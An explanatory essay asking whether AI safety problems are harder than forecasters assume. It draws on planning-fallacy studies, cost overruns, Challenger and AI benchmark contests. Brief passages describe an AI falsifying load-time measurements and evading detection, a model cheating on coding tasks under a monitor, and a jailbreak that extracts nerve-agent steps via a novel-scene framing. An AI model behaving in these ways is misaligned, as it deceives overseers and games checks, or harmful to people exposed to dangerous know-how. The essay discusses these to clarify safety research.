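# Why the difficulty of unsolved AI safety problems may be underestimated

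## What would it mean to underestimate an AI safety problem?

AI safety research aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through error, misuse, or because the people running a system lose control of it. Most of it now concerns large language models, which are programs that learn from a very large amount of text and are then trained further to answer questions, write software and carry out tasks. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind build these models and employ many of the researchers who study how to make them safe.

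People who build, regulate or write about AI often say or imply how close the field is to solving its central safety problems. In doing so they make a difficulty estimate, which is a judgment of how much time, effort or luck a solution needs. A difficulty estimate is most useful as a probability that the problem will be solved by a given date. Underestimating a problem means setting that probability too high. This definition is hard to apply because people disagree about what the problems are and what would count as solving them.

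### Four unsolved problems

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals and respect the limits its developers intend, including where nobody can check it. *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, an essay by Holden Karnofsky on Cold Takes, gives an example in which developers want software that makes a website run faster, and the AI system instead writes software that falsifies the loading times. If the developers change the training and then find fewer incidents of this kind, they may have made the system more honest, or they may have made it better at not getting caught.

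Scalable oversight covers methods for judging the work of AI systems when that work is too complex for unaided humans to check. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) compares the difficulty to chess, where a grandmaster easily detects a novice's bad moves but a novice struggles to detect a grandmaster's. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, attributes the difficulty to a loss of ground truth. As long as a human can read a record of the system's work and see what went wrong, developers can fix the fault and try again. They can no longer do this once the work is too complex for the reader to understand.

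A safeguard is robust to hostile inputs if it still works when someone tries to break it. A model might refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent, then answer when the user asks for a scene in a novel where a chemist talks an apprentice through the process. The developer can block that trick after seeing it, but the next user needs only one new trick. The International AI Safety Report of 2025, quoted in the reference page *AI Alignment Approaches*, concluded that no current method could reliably prevent even overtly unsafe outputs.

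Interpretability is the attempt to read a model's internal workings. Cold Takes gives the example of the chess program AlphaZero. Someone who opens up the program to learn why it made a certain move will find a vast set of numbers representing the strengths of connections between artificial neurons, rather than an instruction such as "control the centre of the board". Better interpretability might also settle the case of the falsified loading times, since researchers could look for the deception inside the system instead of inferring it from behaviour.

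### Why "solved" has no agreed test

Researchers don't agree on what would count as solving any of these problems, and they disagree most about alignment. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (Martin, 2023) gives two standards for a method that works "well enough". The strict standard requires the method to keep working however intelligent the system becomes. The looser one requires only that the method align a system capable enough to reduce the overall danger, for instance by doing safety research. If a method met only the looser standard, one researcher could consider alignment solved while another thought the hard part had not begun.

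The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2025), separates solving the problem from avoiding it, which people could do by never building the dangerous kind of system. He counts the problem as solved when people can build superintelligent agents that do not seek power in unintended ways, and can get the main benefits of such agents. He does not require that safety hold at every later level of capability, or that the agents share human values. The essay *why solving alignment is likely a category mistake* rejects the search for a point at which alignment is finished, and compares that search to expecting a single paper to deliver geopolitical stability. If that is right, the question "how close is a solution?" has no answer, but a narrower question, such as whether a given safeguard will fail by a given date, still does.

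Even the word "alignment" covers different aims, and Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) distinguish three in *Position*. Some researchers call a system aligned if it reliably does the task its users or developers set. Others ask whether a system, once in use, worsens undesirable social trends, such as the spread of misinformation. A third group wants to prevent future systems from pursuing goals of their own and taking control away from humans.

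Suppose a developer halves the rate at which its model makes up facts. Researchers who care about reliable task performance or misinformation would see progress. A researcher who worries about takeover may see none, or even a step backwards, because a model that knows the facts better could also be better at deceiving its overseers. Jha and colleagues make a conceptual argument that these aims conflict. They leave open how much reducing made-up facts actually increases a model's capacity to deceive, and they grant that some work, such as filtering harmful material out of training data, can serve several aims at once.

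The size of the conflict is therefore unknown, but the two reports of progress would differ even if there were no conflict. Work that makes today's products more reliable might contribute nothing to the control of much more capable systems. *Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment* (2026) argues that making Claude, Anthropic's model, friendly is a different achievement from making a superintelligence safe to build. Two honest people can look at the same test results and report "a great deal of progress" and "almost none" without either making a forecasting error, because they are forecasting different things.

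### A scale of difficulty

In 2023 Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, posted an informal scale for the difficulty of alignment. It runs from "trivial" through the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP to "impossible". The steam engine stands for a problem that engineers can solve by trying things and fixing what fails. Apollo stands for one that takes an enormous, expensive effort but can be solved. P versus NP is an open question in computer science about whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answer it can quickly check. Mathematicians have worked on it since 1971, and nobody knows what new idea would settle it, so money alone may not help.

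The scale is most useful to someone who considers several points on it instead of picking one. Anthropic did this in 2023, when it described optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios and planned for all of them. Hubinger later used Olah's scale to argue that Apollo-level difficulty was still a real possibility. A person can divide 100% probability among the points on the scale, estimate the chance of success by a given date at each point, and combine these into an overall probability of success by that date. The table does this for two hypothetical researchers, one cautious and one hopeful.

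| Difficulty | Cautious researcher's weight | Hopeful researcher's weight | Chance of success by 2035 at that difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 10% | 30% | 95% |
| Steam engine | 30% | 45% | 80% |
| Apollo programme | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| P versus NP | 15% | 4% | 2% |
| Impossible | 5% | 1% | 0% |
| Overall chance of success by 2035 | 46% | 71% | |

Each overall figure is the sum of each weight multiplied by the matching chance in the last column. For the cautious researcher, this is 0.095 + 0.24 + 0.12 + 0.003 + 0, or about 46%. The two researchers' overall figures differ by 25 points even though they agree on every entry in the last column.

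The last column is also open to dispute. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* argues that people could fail at an easy problem. In 1769 Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle without brakes, which no earlier steam device had needed, and he allegedly drove it into a wall. Cugnot could repair his machine, but the developers of a superintelligent system might not get a second attempt, or might skip necessary work because a competitor was close behind. If the cautious researcher accepts this and cuts the chance of success in the steam-engine case from 80% to 40%, the overall figure drops from 46% to 34%, even though the technical problem is no harder.

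Readers also disagree about what the marks measure. In the comments on that essay, one reader takes "steam engine" to mean that current methods of training and testing, or similar ones, will keep working up to superintelligence. Another takes it to mean the same total effort as the steam engine required, however people spend it. Martin tries to remove the ambiguity by tying each of ten levels to the technique that would suffice. At level 2, training on human ratings of a model's answers is enough. Level 4 needs scalable oversight, level 6 adds advanced interpretability, and at level 10 alignment is impossible. This is more precise, but he ordered the levels by his own judgment, and the scale does not measure the distances between them. He gives only a rough impression that the jumps from level 5 to 6 and 7 to 8 are big.

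### Four explanations for one broken promise

Suppose a company announces in January that by December it will have a monitor that catches 99% of its model's attempts to cheat on programming tasks. In December, the monitor catches 80%. At least four different histories could explain the shortfall.

The forecast may simply have been mistaken. The head of the monitoring team had good grounds for thinking success 70% likely, and about seven in ten of her earlier 70% forecasts had come true, but this one did not. Nothing here needs correcting, except perhaps the announcement, which left out the 30% chance of failure.

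A biased forecaster might have sincerely given thirty earlier projects a 70% chance of success, when only twelve succeeded. She has an optimism bias, a tendency across many forecasts to expect better results than occur. Showing her the record might help, since she believes her forecasts. The planning fallacy, predicting that one's own project will go faster or cheaper than similar projects have gone, is closely related.

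It would not help if nobody at the company believed the announcement. Perhaps she gave the chief executive a sound estimate of 30%, and he promised the monitor anyway because he was raising money. That is strategic misrepresentation, which means stating a more favourable forecast than one believes in order to win money, approval or support. People can also publicly exaggerate a danger. For example, a campaigner who privately puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% might tell reporters it is 50% to get attention.

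Or the company may have knowingly accepted a risk. It published the 30% estimate alongside the target, and its board released the model before the monitor was ready because it expected a rival to release something less safe. The board did not underestimate anything. A critic could still object that the public bears the danger and had no vote, but a better forecast would not settle that objection, because it is about who may take which risks.

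These histories can look nearly the same from outside. An observer needs the forecaster's track record to tell a mistake from a bias. Proving misrepresentation takes evidence of what people believed at the time, such as internal documents. To show that the board knowingly accepted the risk, the observer needs an estimate that the board saw before it decided. Many accusations of underestimation are made without any of this evidence.

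### How many failures show a bias?

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. About three in ten of her 70% forecasts should fail, so one failure is consistent with good calibration, but it is still some evidence of bias. Suppose a biased forecaster's 70% forecasts come true only 40% of the time. Each of them fails with probability 0.6, compared with 0.3 for a calibrated forecaster, so a single failure doubles the odds of bias. Someone who initially thought bias was 20% likely should now think it is about 33% likely.

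If a calibrated forecaster makes ten independent forecasts with 70% confidence in each, the probability that all ten fail is 0.3^10, or about one in 170,000. The odds of bias double with each failure, so ten failures raise them roughly a thousandfold. Mixed results are weaker evidence, since a calibrated forecaster will see five or fewer successes in ten about 15% of the time, and four or fewer about 5% of the time.

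The direction of forecasting errors matters as much as their number. Signed error measures direction by subtracting the outcome from the forecast, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. A 70% forecast has an error of +0.7 if it fails and −0.3 if it succeeds, so the errors of ten such forecasts with seven successes add up to zero. A positive average shows a bias towards optimism, and a negative average shows a bias towards pessimism. A mild bias is hard to detect. If 70% forecasts come true 55% of the time, the gap reaches twice its expected random variation only after about forty independent forecasts, and a test with that many forecasts would still miss the bias nearly half the time.

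All of this arithmetic assumes that the forecasts are independent, and forecasts about AI safety often aren't. Ten researchers may each give a different project a 70% chance of success, with every project relying on the same assumption about how models learn. If that assumption is false, all ten projects fail together, and the ten failures are little more evidence than one. Selecting forecasts after the results are known can be just as misleading. Among 400 calibrated people who each make five independent 70% forecasts, about one will be wrong all five times by chance, and an article about only that person would make them look badly overconfident. A fair test uses a set of forecasts chosen before anyone knows the results, and it counts warnings that proved wrong as well as promises that did.

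To score a forecast, we need a date, a criterion and an outcome that someone can observe. "We are making good progress on alignment" has none of these. We could score a forecast that gives a 70% chance that an outside team with 1,000 hours of access to a given model will fail to get instructions for a nerve agent out of it by 31 December 2027, because we will know on that date whether the team failed.

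A precise question about difficulty can still measure something else. A small play-money prediction market, *How difficult will Anthropic say the AI alignment problem is?*, gives 11% to the company's optimistic scenario, 56% to the intermediate one, 4% to the pessimistic one, and 29% to no such statement before 2030. Anyone can check the outcome, but traders are betting on what Anthropic will say, and a company can be wrong about the difficulty of alignment or have reasons not to state it frankly.

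Some sceptics doubt that the risk of an AI catastrophe can be given a number at all. An essay from the venture capital firm Pebblebed calls worries about "strong AI safety" insufficiently falsifiable to justify extreme measures, and describes the probability of an AI catastrophe as "a type error, not a number". The objection has some force against a single probability for the fate of humanity, which can't be scored against a track record, but much less against forecasts of how a named safeguard will do on a named test, which can be scored repeatedly. It is hard to draw conclusions about the larger problem from these narrower forecasts. Anthropic warned in 2023 that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like the optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist, so a forecaster could be right about every milestone and wrong about what comes after them.

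## How optimistic are forecasts of technical projects in general?

Few people have made dated, checkable forecasts about AI safety, and most of those forecasts are recent. Builders of roads, tunnels and software have left a much longer record. They usually have to state a cost and a completion date before a project is approved, and the actual cost is recorded later. Researchers have compared forecast and actual costs to find out whether planners tend to be optimistic and, if so, whether they believe their own forecasts.

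### The inside view and the outside view

Kahneman and Tversky (1977) noticed in *Intuitive Prediction* that scientists and writers keep underestimating how long their projects will take, even after missing many earlier deadlines. The 1979 version of this report made the error famous as the planning fallacy. Kahneman and Tversky attributed it to the kind of information people use. Someone predicting the sales of a new novel can think about its author, style and plot, or can look up how many copies similar novels usually sell. The first approach is called the inside view, and the second, which relies on a reference class of similar cases, is called the outside view.

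The inside view tends to produce optimism because plans have many ways to fail. A building opens on time only if no supplier is late, no workers strike and the weather holds. Suppose ten such events are independent and each has a 10% chance of delaying the project. Any one of them is unlikely enough to leave out of the plan, but the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. Planners who sense this add a margin for delay, but Kahneman and Tversky thought the margin was rarely big enough, because people stay too close to their initial estimate.

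In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman recounts his own experience of over-optimistic forecasting. In the 1970s he led a team writing a school textbook on judgment and decision making for the Israeli Ministry of Education. After a year of work, he asked each member to write down privately how much longer the book would take, and the answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how other teams had fared from the same point. Fox realised that about 40% had never finished, and he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years. He rated Kahneman's team slightly below average.

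The team carried on and finished eight years later, by which time the ministry had lost interest. Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's figures a fluke, and one anecdote can't validate a method. The story is useful because Fox had known about the other teams all along. His own written estimate had still been about two years, because he hadn't connected what he knew with his forecast until Kahneman asked.

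### Late theses

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, tested the idea on 37 psychology students who were finishing their honours theses at the University of Waterloo in Canada. An interviewer phoned each student and asked for three predictions of when the thesis would be in: the most accurate one they could give, one if everything went as well as it possibly could, and one if everything went as badly as it possibly could. The course coordinator recorded when each thesis arrived.

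On average, the students predicted they would take 33.9 days and took 55.5. Only 29.7% finished by the date they had given as their most accurate prediction. Their worst-case predictions averaged 48.6 days, and just over half of the students took longer than even their own worst case. These averages leave out four students who still hadn't submitted two semesters later, so the real average delay was longer.

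The predictions were still useful, because students who expected to take longer generally did, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times. A supervisor who knew the typical overrun could have multiplied each prediction by about 1.6 to get a good estimate of when each student would finish.

In later experiments, Buehler and colleagues asked students to think aloud while predicting. The students mostly described how the work ahead would go and paid little attention to earlier work. When they explained earlier delays, they blamed outside events that seemed unlikely to happen again. The optimism disappeared when the experimenters told students to connect relevant past experience with the new prediction. People who predicted somebody else's finishing time guessed too late, so having nothing to gain does not make an outsider's gloomier forecast more trustworthy.

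### Roads, railways and software

The best-known data on large projects come from Bent Flyvbjerg. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared estimated and actual construction costs for 258 transport projects in 20 countries, worth about $90 billion. It used the estimates made at the time of the decision to build and adjusted for inflation. Costs exceeded the estimate in 86% of projects and were 28% higher than estimated on average. The average overrun was 45% for the 58 railways, 34% for the 33 bridges and tunnels, and 20% for the 167 roads.

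Software projects have a similar reputation, though it is partly undeserved. In *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation*, Moløkken and Jørgensen reviewed ten surveys of 36 to 598 respondents each. They concluded that 60–80% of projects overran their budget or schedule, and that the average overrun in cost or effort was probably 30–40%. None of the surveys used a random sample, and the reported response rates ranged from 23% to 51%.

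The figure most people in the industry knew was much worse. It came from the 1994 "Chaos Report" by the Standish Group, a consultancy, and readers have interpreted it as an average overrun of either 189% or 89%. When Moløkken and Jørgensen asked how the firm had chosen its projects, it refused to tell them, citing "business secrets". Its questionnaire also seemed to have no option for a project that came in early, so a manager would have had to report it as less than 20% over. In *How Large Are Software Cost Overruns?*, Jørgensen and Moløkken doubted that the figure was valid at all, though governments had used it in official reports. Jørgensen later suggested that the sample had contained too many problem projects. Moløkken and Jørgensen also noted that such a figure might spread because consultants can use it to sell advice on estimation and researchers can cite it to show that their subject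 matters.

*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) compares estimated and actual costs for 4,677 IT projects. On average, a project cost 1.8 times its estimate. But the median project cost exactly as much as estimated, and overruns were about as common as underruns. A small share of projects with very large overruns raised the average. In the most extreme case, a minor customisation budgeted at $1,500 cost $425,000.

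| Forecasts | Sample | Share over the estimate | Average excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thesis dates (Buehler and colleagues) | 37 students | 70% | 64% |
| Transport costs (Flyvbjerg and colleagues) | 258 projects | 86% | 28% |
| Software cost, effort or schedule (Moløkken and Jørgensen) | ten surveys | 60–80% | 30–40% |
| IT costs (Flyvbjerg and colleagues) | 4,677 projects | about half | 80% |

IT planners' estimates can match the median cost and still be 80% too low on average, because a few projects cost far more than estimated. For example, ten projects might each have an estimate of £1 million. Five cost £0.9 million, four cost £1.1 million and one costs £9 million. The median cost is £1 million, but the average is £1.79 million. The forecasts were fine if the planners meant that each project was as likely to cost less than the estimate as more, but a finance department that added up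 the ten estimates to set a total budget would be £7.9 million short.

Part of the apparent optimism can come from people using a number differently from how the forecaster meant it. The IT planners typically presented their estimates as the most likely cost, which is lower than the average cost when a few projects run far over budget. This can't explain the transport figures, where costs exceeded the estimate six times as often as they did not, so the typical forecast was too low as well as the average one.

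### Do the forecasters believe it?

In their transport paper, subtitled "Error or Lie?", Flyvbjerg and colleagues concluded that strategic misrepresentation best explained the low cost estimates. They argued that if planners were making honest mistakes, about as many projects should come in under the estimate as over it, and the mistakes should shrink as methods and experience improve. Their data showed no improvement over 70 years, and they found it hard to believe that a whole profession could stay innocently optimistic for that long. Promoters also have a reason to understate costs, because a low estimate makes approval more likely and they seldom face consequences for being wrong.

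Flyvbjerg and colleagues had some direct evidence from Martin Wachs, who had interviewed planners, engineers and economists about American public transport projects. His interviewees told him again and again that they had "cooked" forecasts to get projects started. One planner had repeatedly lowered the cost forecast and raised the passenger forecast to please an elected official. An accusation of lying needs this kind of evidence, but Wachs had a small sample and acknowledged that most of his evidence was circumstantial. Flyvbjerg and colleagues did not claim final proof either, and proposed interviewing a large number of forecasters about their intentions.

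Their argument from the lack of learning is weaker than it looks. In a class survey, Buehler's students reported finishing about two-thirds of their earlier projects later than expected, and students like them still made optimistic predictions. Fox knew of textbooks that had taken seven years, yet he wrote down an estimate of two. Evidently, people can know how long past projects took and fail to use that knowledge. Selection could also sustain the bias even if nobody lies. If officials choose whichever proposal looks cheapest, they will tend to choose one whose cost somebody has honestly underestimated, an effect known as the winner's curse.

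Jørgensen's summary of the software research, InfoQ's *What We Do and Don't Know about Software Development Effort Estimation*, comes close to comparing similar forecasters who have different amounts to gain. He puts the average overrun at around 30%, but reports that the tendency to underestimate is strongest where firms bid against each other on price. In-house developers, who don't have to win a contract, show no such tendency and may even overestimate. This is good evidence that incentives matter, but it doesn't show that the bidders were lying, because clients who pick the lowest bid will select honest underestimates too.

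Pressure can also change what people sincerely believe. Jørgensen describes developers who learn the client's budget before they estimate the work and, without noticing, produce estimates too close to it. Their emails would not contain a secret, higher estimate, because they believe the one they gave.

Other evidence is mixed on whether forecasters mislead deliberately or are sincerely too optimistic. Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggested that roads have smaller overruns than railways partly because much American road funding is allocated by formula, while cities compete for rail grants. That fits deliberate misrepresentation, but railways and tunnels may also just be harder to build. Kahneman and Tversky reported that people often underestimate costs and durations even when they are penalized for it, which is hard to explain as a strategy. A reader's comment on the LessWrong essay *Planning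 Fallacy* quotes a Wikipedia summary of an experiment in which the optimism disappeared when predictions were anonymous. If that result is sound, some of the bias comes from a wish to look good. But the account is third-hand, and Kahneman's textbook team wrote down their estimates privately and were still badly wrong.

Most of the overrun studies include only the public estimate for each project, with no private estimate to compare it with. They therefore show that forecasts were too low much more firmly than they show why.

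Each explanation probably applies to some projects, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how many projects each one explains. The thesis study shows that forecasts can be optimistic even when no contract or budget is at stake.

### The Challenger estimates

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated. In an appendix to its report, he wrote that estimates of the risk of a fatal failure within the shuttle programme ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. Working engineers gave the higher estimates, and managers at NASA, the US space agency, gave the very low ones.

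Engineers disagreed with each other, as well as with management, about how likely the shuttle's main engines were to fail. NASA's engineers at the Marshall Space Flight Center estimated 1 in 300, while engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer, estimated 1 in 10,000. An independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable. Management said 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that at this rate NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

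A safety officer had looked at nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, the type the shuttle used as boosters, and found that 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer estimate for a mature design, and that great care might bring the rate below 1 in 100. The shuttle flew 135 times before it retired in 2011, and NASA lost two vehicles. If the risk had been 1 in 100 on every flight, the chance of losing at least two would have been about 39%. At 1 in 100,000, it would have been about one in a million.

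Feynman offered two explanations for management's figure. Managers might have wanted to assure the government of success to keep the money coming, or they might have sincerely believed the figure and been badly out of touch with their engineers. These are again misrepresentation and error, and he couldn't tell which it was even though he had the private estimates.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) makes a strong case that the error was sincere. The accident began in a joint of one of the boosters, where rubber O-rings were supposed to seal in hot gas. Engineers first found heat damage to an O-ring after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, although the design did not allow for any. They analysed the damage, decided that enough of a safety margin remained, and flew again. When later flights came back with similar or worse damage, it either fell within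 what they had already accepted or they widened what they accepted to include it. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. She had expected to find that managers broke the rules under pressure to launch, but she found that people had mostly followed them.

On the night before Challenger's launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, advised against flying in the unusual cold. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers overruled them. The shuttle had by then made 24 flights without losing a crew, but this record was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. The chance of 24 safe flights was 79% if the risk per flight was 1 in 100, as the engineers estimated, and almost 100% if it was 1 in 100,000, as management estimated. The record was therefore only about 1.3 times as likely under management's estimate as under the engineers'. The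 O-ring damage on earlier flights was much stronger evidence about the risk, but people had come to regard it as normal.

Challenger shows how people can come to discount a warning that nobody hid, and how little they can learn about a rare failure from a short run of successes. But people study it because it ended in disaster, so it can't show how often organisations underestimate risk.

### Disputes over the evidence

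Critics have attacked how researchers measure overruns and how they choose which projects to study. Suppose a government approves a tunnel at £100 million, signs a contract for £130 million after detailed surveys, and ends up paying £140 million. The overrun is 40% measured from the approval, but about 8% measured from the contract. In a 2018 article called *Debunking Fake News in a Post-Truth Era*, Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui made Flyvbjerg's use of the earlier baseline one of their main targets, and rejected his claim that promoters lie. Flyvbjerg and twelve co-authors replied the next year and accused the pair of statistical errors.

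Projects also change along the way, so the final cost and the early estimate may cover different plans. Builders of the Blue Line, a light railway in Los Angeles, added safer crossings, better pavements and new fences to the original plan. Flyvbjerg and colleagues had answered this kind of objection in 2002, arguing that the accuracy of the early estimate is what matters because officials use it to decide whether to build. They added that promoters often leave out safety and environmental costs they could have foreseen, then introduce them gradually.

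That defence is fair if we want to know whether decision makers had good information, but it is a poor basis for judging the engineers, who may have estimated the cost of the original design correctly. The same problem would arise with an AI safety project. If a developer promises to make one model resistant to hostile inputs, then spends an extra year on a newer model that can also browse the web, not all of the delay comes from a bad forecast.

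The sampling problem is harder to settle. Flyvbjerg and colleagues used the 258 projects, out of 343, for which they could get good enough data. They argued that the true average overrun was probably higher, because managers of failing projects have reasons to hide their accounts. In the IT study, only 29 of the 367 firms approached agreed to share data, and the sample contained no cancelled projects. However, James Odeck's 2004 study of 620 Norwegian road projects found an average overrun of about 8%, well below Flyvbjerg's 20% for roads. Large public works probably exceed their cost estimates more often than not, but the size of the overrun depends so much on the country, the type of project and the baseline that a figure such as 28% is not a reliable guide to other fields.

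Some of the psychological evidence for optimism may be a statistical artifact. In many studies of "unrealistic optimism", experimenters ask people whether they are more or less likely than average to suffer some misfortune. Most answer "less likely", and the experimenters conclude that people are biased, on the assumption that most people can't be below average. *Unrealistic Optimism About Future Life Events* (Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn, 2011) shows that unbiased people can give the same answers. Suppose 5 students in 100 will get a certain illness, and everyone knows which 5. On a scale from −3 (much less likely than average) to +3 (much more likely), the 95 healthy students each answer −1, a little below average, and the 5 who will fall ill answer +3. The group's average answer is −0.8, which looks like optimism although nobody has made a mistake.

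Punit Shah, Harris, Hahn and others made a related argument in 2016 about experiments in which people seem to learn more from good news than from bad. They showed that the standard method could make simulated agents look optimistic even when the agents updated their beliefs perfectly rationally. Neil Garrett and Tali Sharot, who defend those experiments, dispute this and report that the bias still appears in better tests.

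Neither argument weakens the case for the planning fallacy much, because Buehler and colleagues asked students when they would finish their theses and then checked when they did, rather than asking how they compared with the average student. The dispute does show that a general claim that "humans are optimistic" is poor support for the claim that AI researchers underestimate a problem. Forecasts with recorded outcomes are much better evidence.

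Some projects beat their plans, and half of the IT projects cost no more than expected. The Human Genome Project, for example, began in 1990 with a plan to read the full sequence of human DNA in 15 years for about $3 billion. Its leaders announced completion in April 2003, more than two years early, and the US government's share had cost about $2.7 billion in 1991 prices. Sequencing machines had become much faster, and from 1998 a private company, Celera, was competing to finish first.

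When the Human Genome Project was declared complete, about 8% of the genome remained unread because those stretches were too repetitive for the methods of the time. Another group of scientists published them only in 2022. The project still met the goal its leaders had set in advance. If they had promised the entire sequence, it would count as nearly two decades late.

### When nobody knows whether a solution exists

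In 1990 biologists already had a method for reading DNA and knew there was a sequence to read, but they needed to read it faster and more cheaply. On Olah's scale of difficulty, this was an Apollo-type problem. The railways and most of the software projects were easier still, because their builders had seen many working examples. Some AI safety work is similar. A company that promises a better monitor for its model by December is running a software project, and the record of past software projects is a sensible place to start a forecast. Forecasters call this reference class forecasting.

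A method for keeping a superintelligent system under control is a different kind of goal, because nobody has developed such a method and it may not be possible. Kahneman and Tversky saw that their own approach was limited for problems like this. Their example was predicting when someone would find an effective cure for leukaemia. They thought such problems were essentially unique, so an expert would have to rely on the details of the case, and that kind of reasoning tends to produce optimism.

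The overrun data also leave out the figure that matters most for open research, the share of projects that never succeed. Every project in Flyvbjerg's two datasets was completed, and the average delay in the thesis study excludes the students who hadn't finished. Suppose a team expects to solve a problem in five years, and half of the comparable teams that succeed take more than ten. If we count only the teams that succeed, the chance of a solution within ten years is 50%. If 40% of comparable teams never succeed, as Fox guessed for textbooks, the chance is 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%.

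Research may also go better than planned, because a single new idea can make years of scheduled work unnecessary. This seldom happens in tunnel construction. Errors in research forecasts could therefore be much larger in both directions than errors in construction forecasts, and we can't infer from the average construction overrun which direction will dominate.

There is no agreed test for when alignment is solved, whereas a tunnel is finished when trains run through it. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, adds that alignment researchers have to show that certain failures will not happen. Aviation regulators can require fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours partly because they know how aircraft fail and have long records of those failures. Navaie argues that a similar numerical target would not make sense for alignment yet, because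 the field has no comparable data on failure rates and no well-defined list of ways to fail.

Kahneman and Tversky suggested partly getting around the lack of similar cases by forecasting a different quantity. Even if two new products have nothing in common except that their developers set a budget, we can compare the percentage by which each went over. In AI safety, we can similarly check how many of the dated predictions and promises published by researchers and companies over the years came true, even though nobody can look up how long it usually takes to align a superintelligence.

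## How have forecasts about AI safety turned out?

Most AI forecasts that give a date are about capabilities. Companies have usually published their safety forecasts as goals, without probabilities. The best documented forecast of safety progress came from a contest mainly about capabilities.

### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and his research group opened a forecasting contest. Through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions, they recruited forecasters to predict the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks, or standard tests, by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025.

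Three of the benchmarks measured capabilities. MATH contains competition mathematics problems, MMLU contains multiple-choice questions from school, university and professional exams, and Something Something v2 tests whether a program can recognise what happens in a video. The fourth, which was about safety, used a collection of small photographs called CIFAR-10 to measure how often a program still labels a picture correctly after someone has altered it slightly to fool the program.

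Each forecaster gave a probability distribution, so Steinhardt could check whether the result fell within the range they thought likely. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool covering all four years. With 60 to 70 participants, that came to about $80 per person per benchmark, or $20 per question.

The forecasters badly underestimated how much AI would progress in mathematics by June 2022. They predicted 12.7% on MATH, and the best system scored 50.3%. On MMLU they predicted 57.1%, and the best system scored 67.5%. Both results fell outside their 90% ranges. Video recognition also beat its forecast, reaching 75.3% against 73.0%. Only robustness fell short, reaching 66.6% against 70.4%. Steinhardt found this somewhat worrying because it suggested that capabilities were advancing quickly and safety slowly.

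The robustness result is weak evidence that people are too optimistic about safety. It fell less than four points short of the forecast, within the range the forecasters had allowed for. Even an unbiased forecaster's midpoint is too high about half the time, so a single shortfall can at most double the odds that the forecasters were biased. The benchmark also tests only whether a program labels altered photographs correctly, which may have little in common with whether a language model refuses dangerous requests.

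How accurate a forecast looks can also depend on lucky timing. Google published the 50.3% result on MATH, from its model Minerva, on the day the forecasts came due. The previous best was about 7%, so if the contest had closed one day earlier, the forecasters would have overestimated progress by about 6 points instead of underestimating it by 38.

Steinhardt considered whether the prizes had been too small for the forecasters to try hard enough. But he had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, to predict the MATH score for 2026. The 2022 score was already at about the 75th percentile of their 2026 forecast.

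Forecasters improved once they had seen some results. In 2021 the Hypermind group predicted that AI would score 21% on the MATH benchmark in June 2023, but the actual score was 69.6%. In July 2022 Steinhardt published forecasts for the same date, and the result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution for MATH and the 66th for the MMLU benchmark. The crowd on Metaculus, a forecasting website, did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters underestimated the MMLU score again.

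Steinhardt's 2023 follow-up scored only the MATH and MMLU forecasts, but researchers kept publishing robustness results. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues) reported robustness of about 71% in February 2023, about eight months after the June 2022 date forecast for that level. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reported about 74%. It estimated that with further scaling, robustness would level off near 90%, roughly where people also start to mislabel the altered pictures.

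Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed forecasts on a larger set of 69 resolved questions about AI progress, which the funder Open Philanthropy had commissioned. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Across all the questions, Prieto found no evidence of bias in either direction.

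### Forecasts of danger in 2025

AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked 421 people to forecast what would happen in AI during 2025. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, analysed the results. The median forecast was almost exactly right on two of five benchmarks, which covered machine learning research and advanced mathematics. It was 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test and 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test. The forecast for SWE-bench Verified may have been too high partly because the test was faulty. OpenAI audited 138 of the test's 500 problems in February 2026 and found that at least 59% of those audited could reject correct solutions, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

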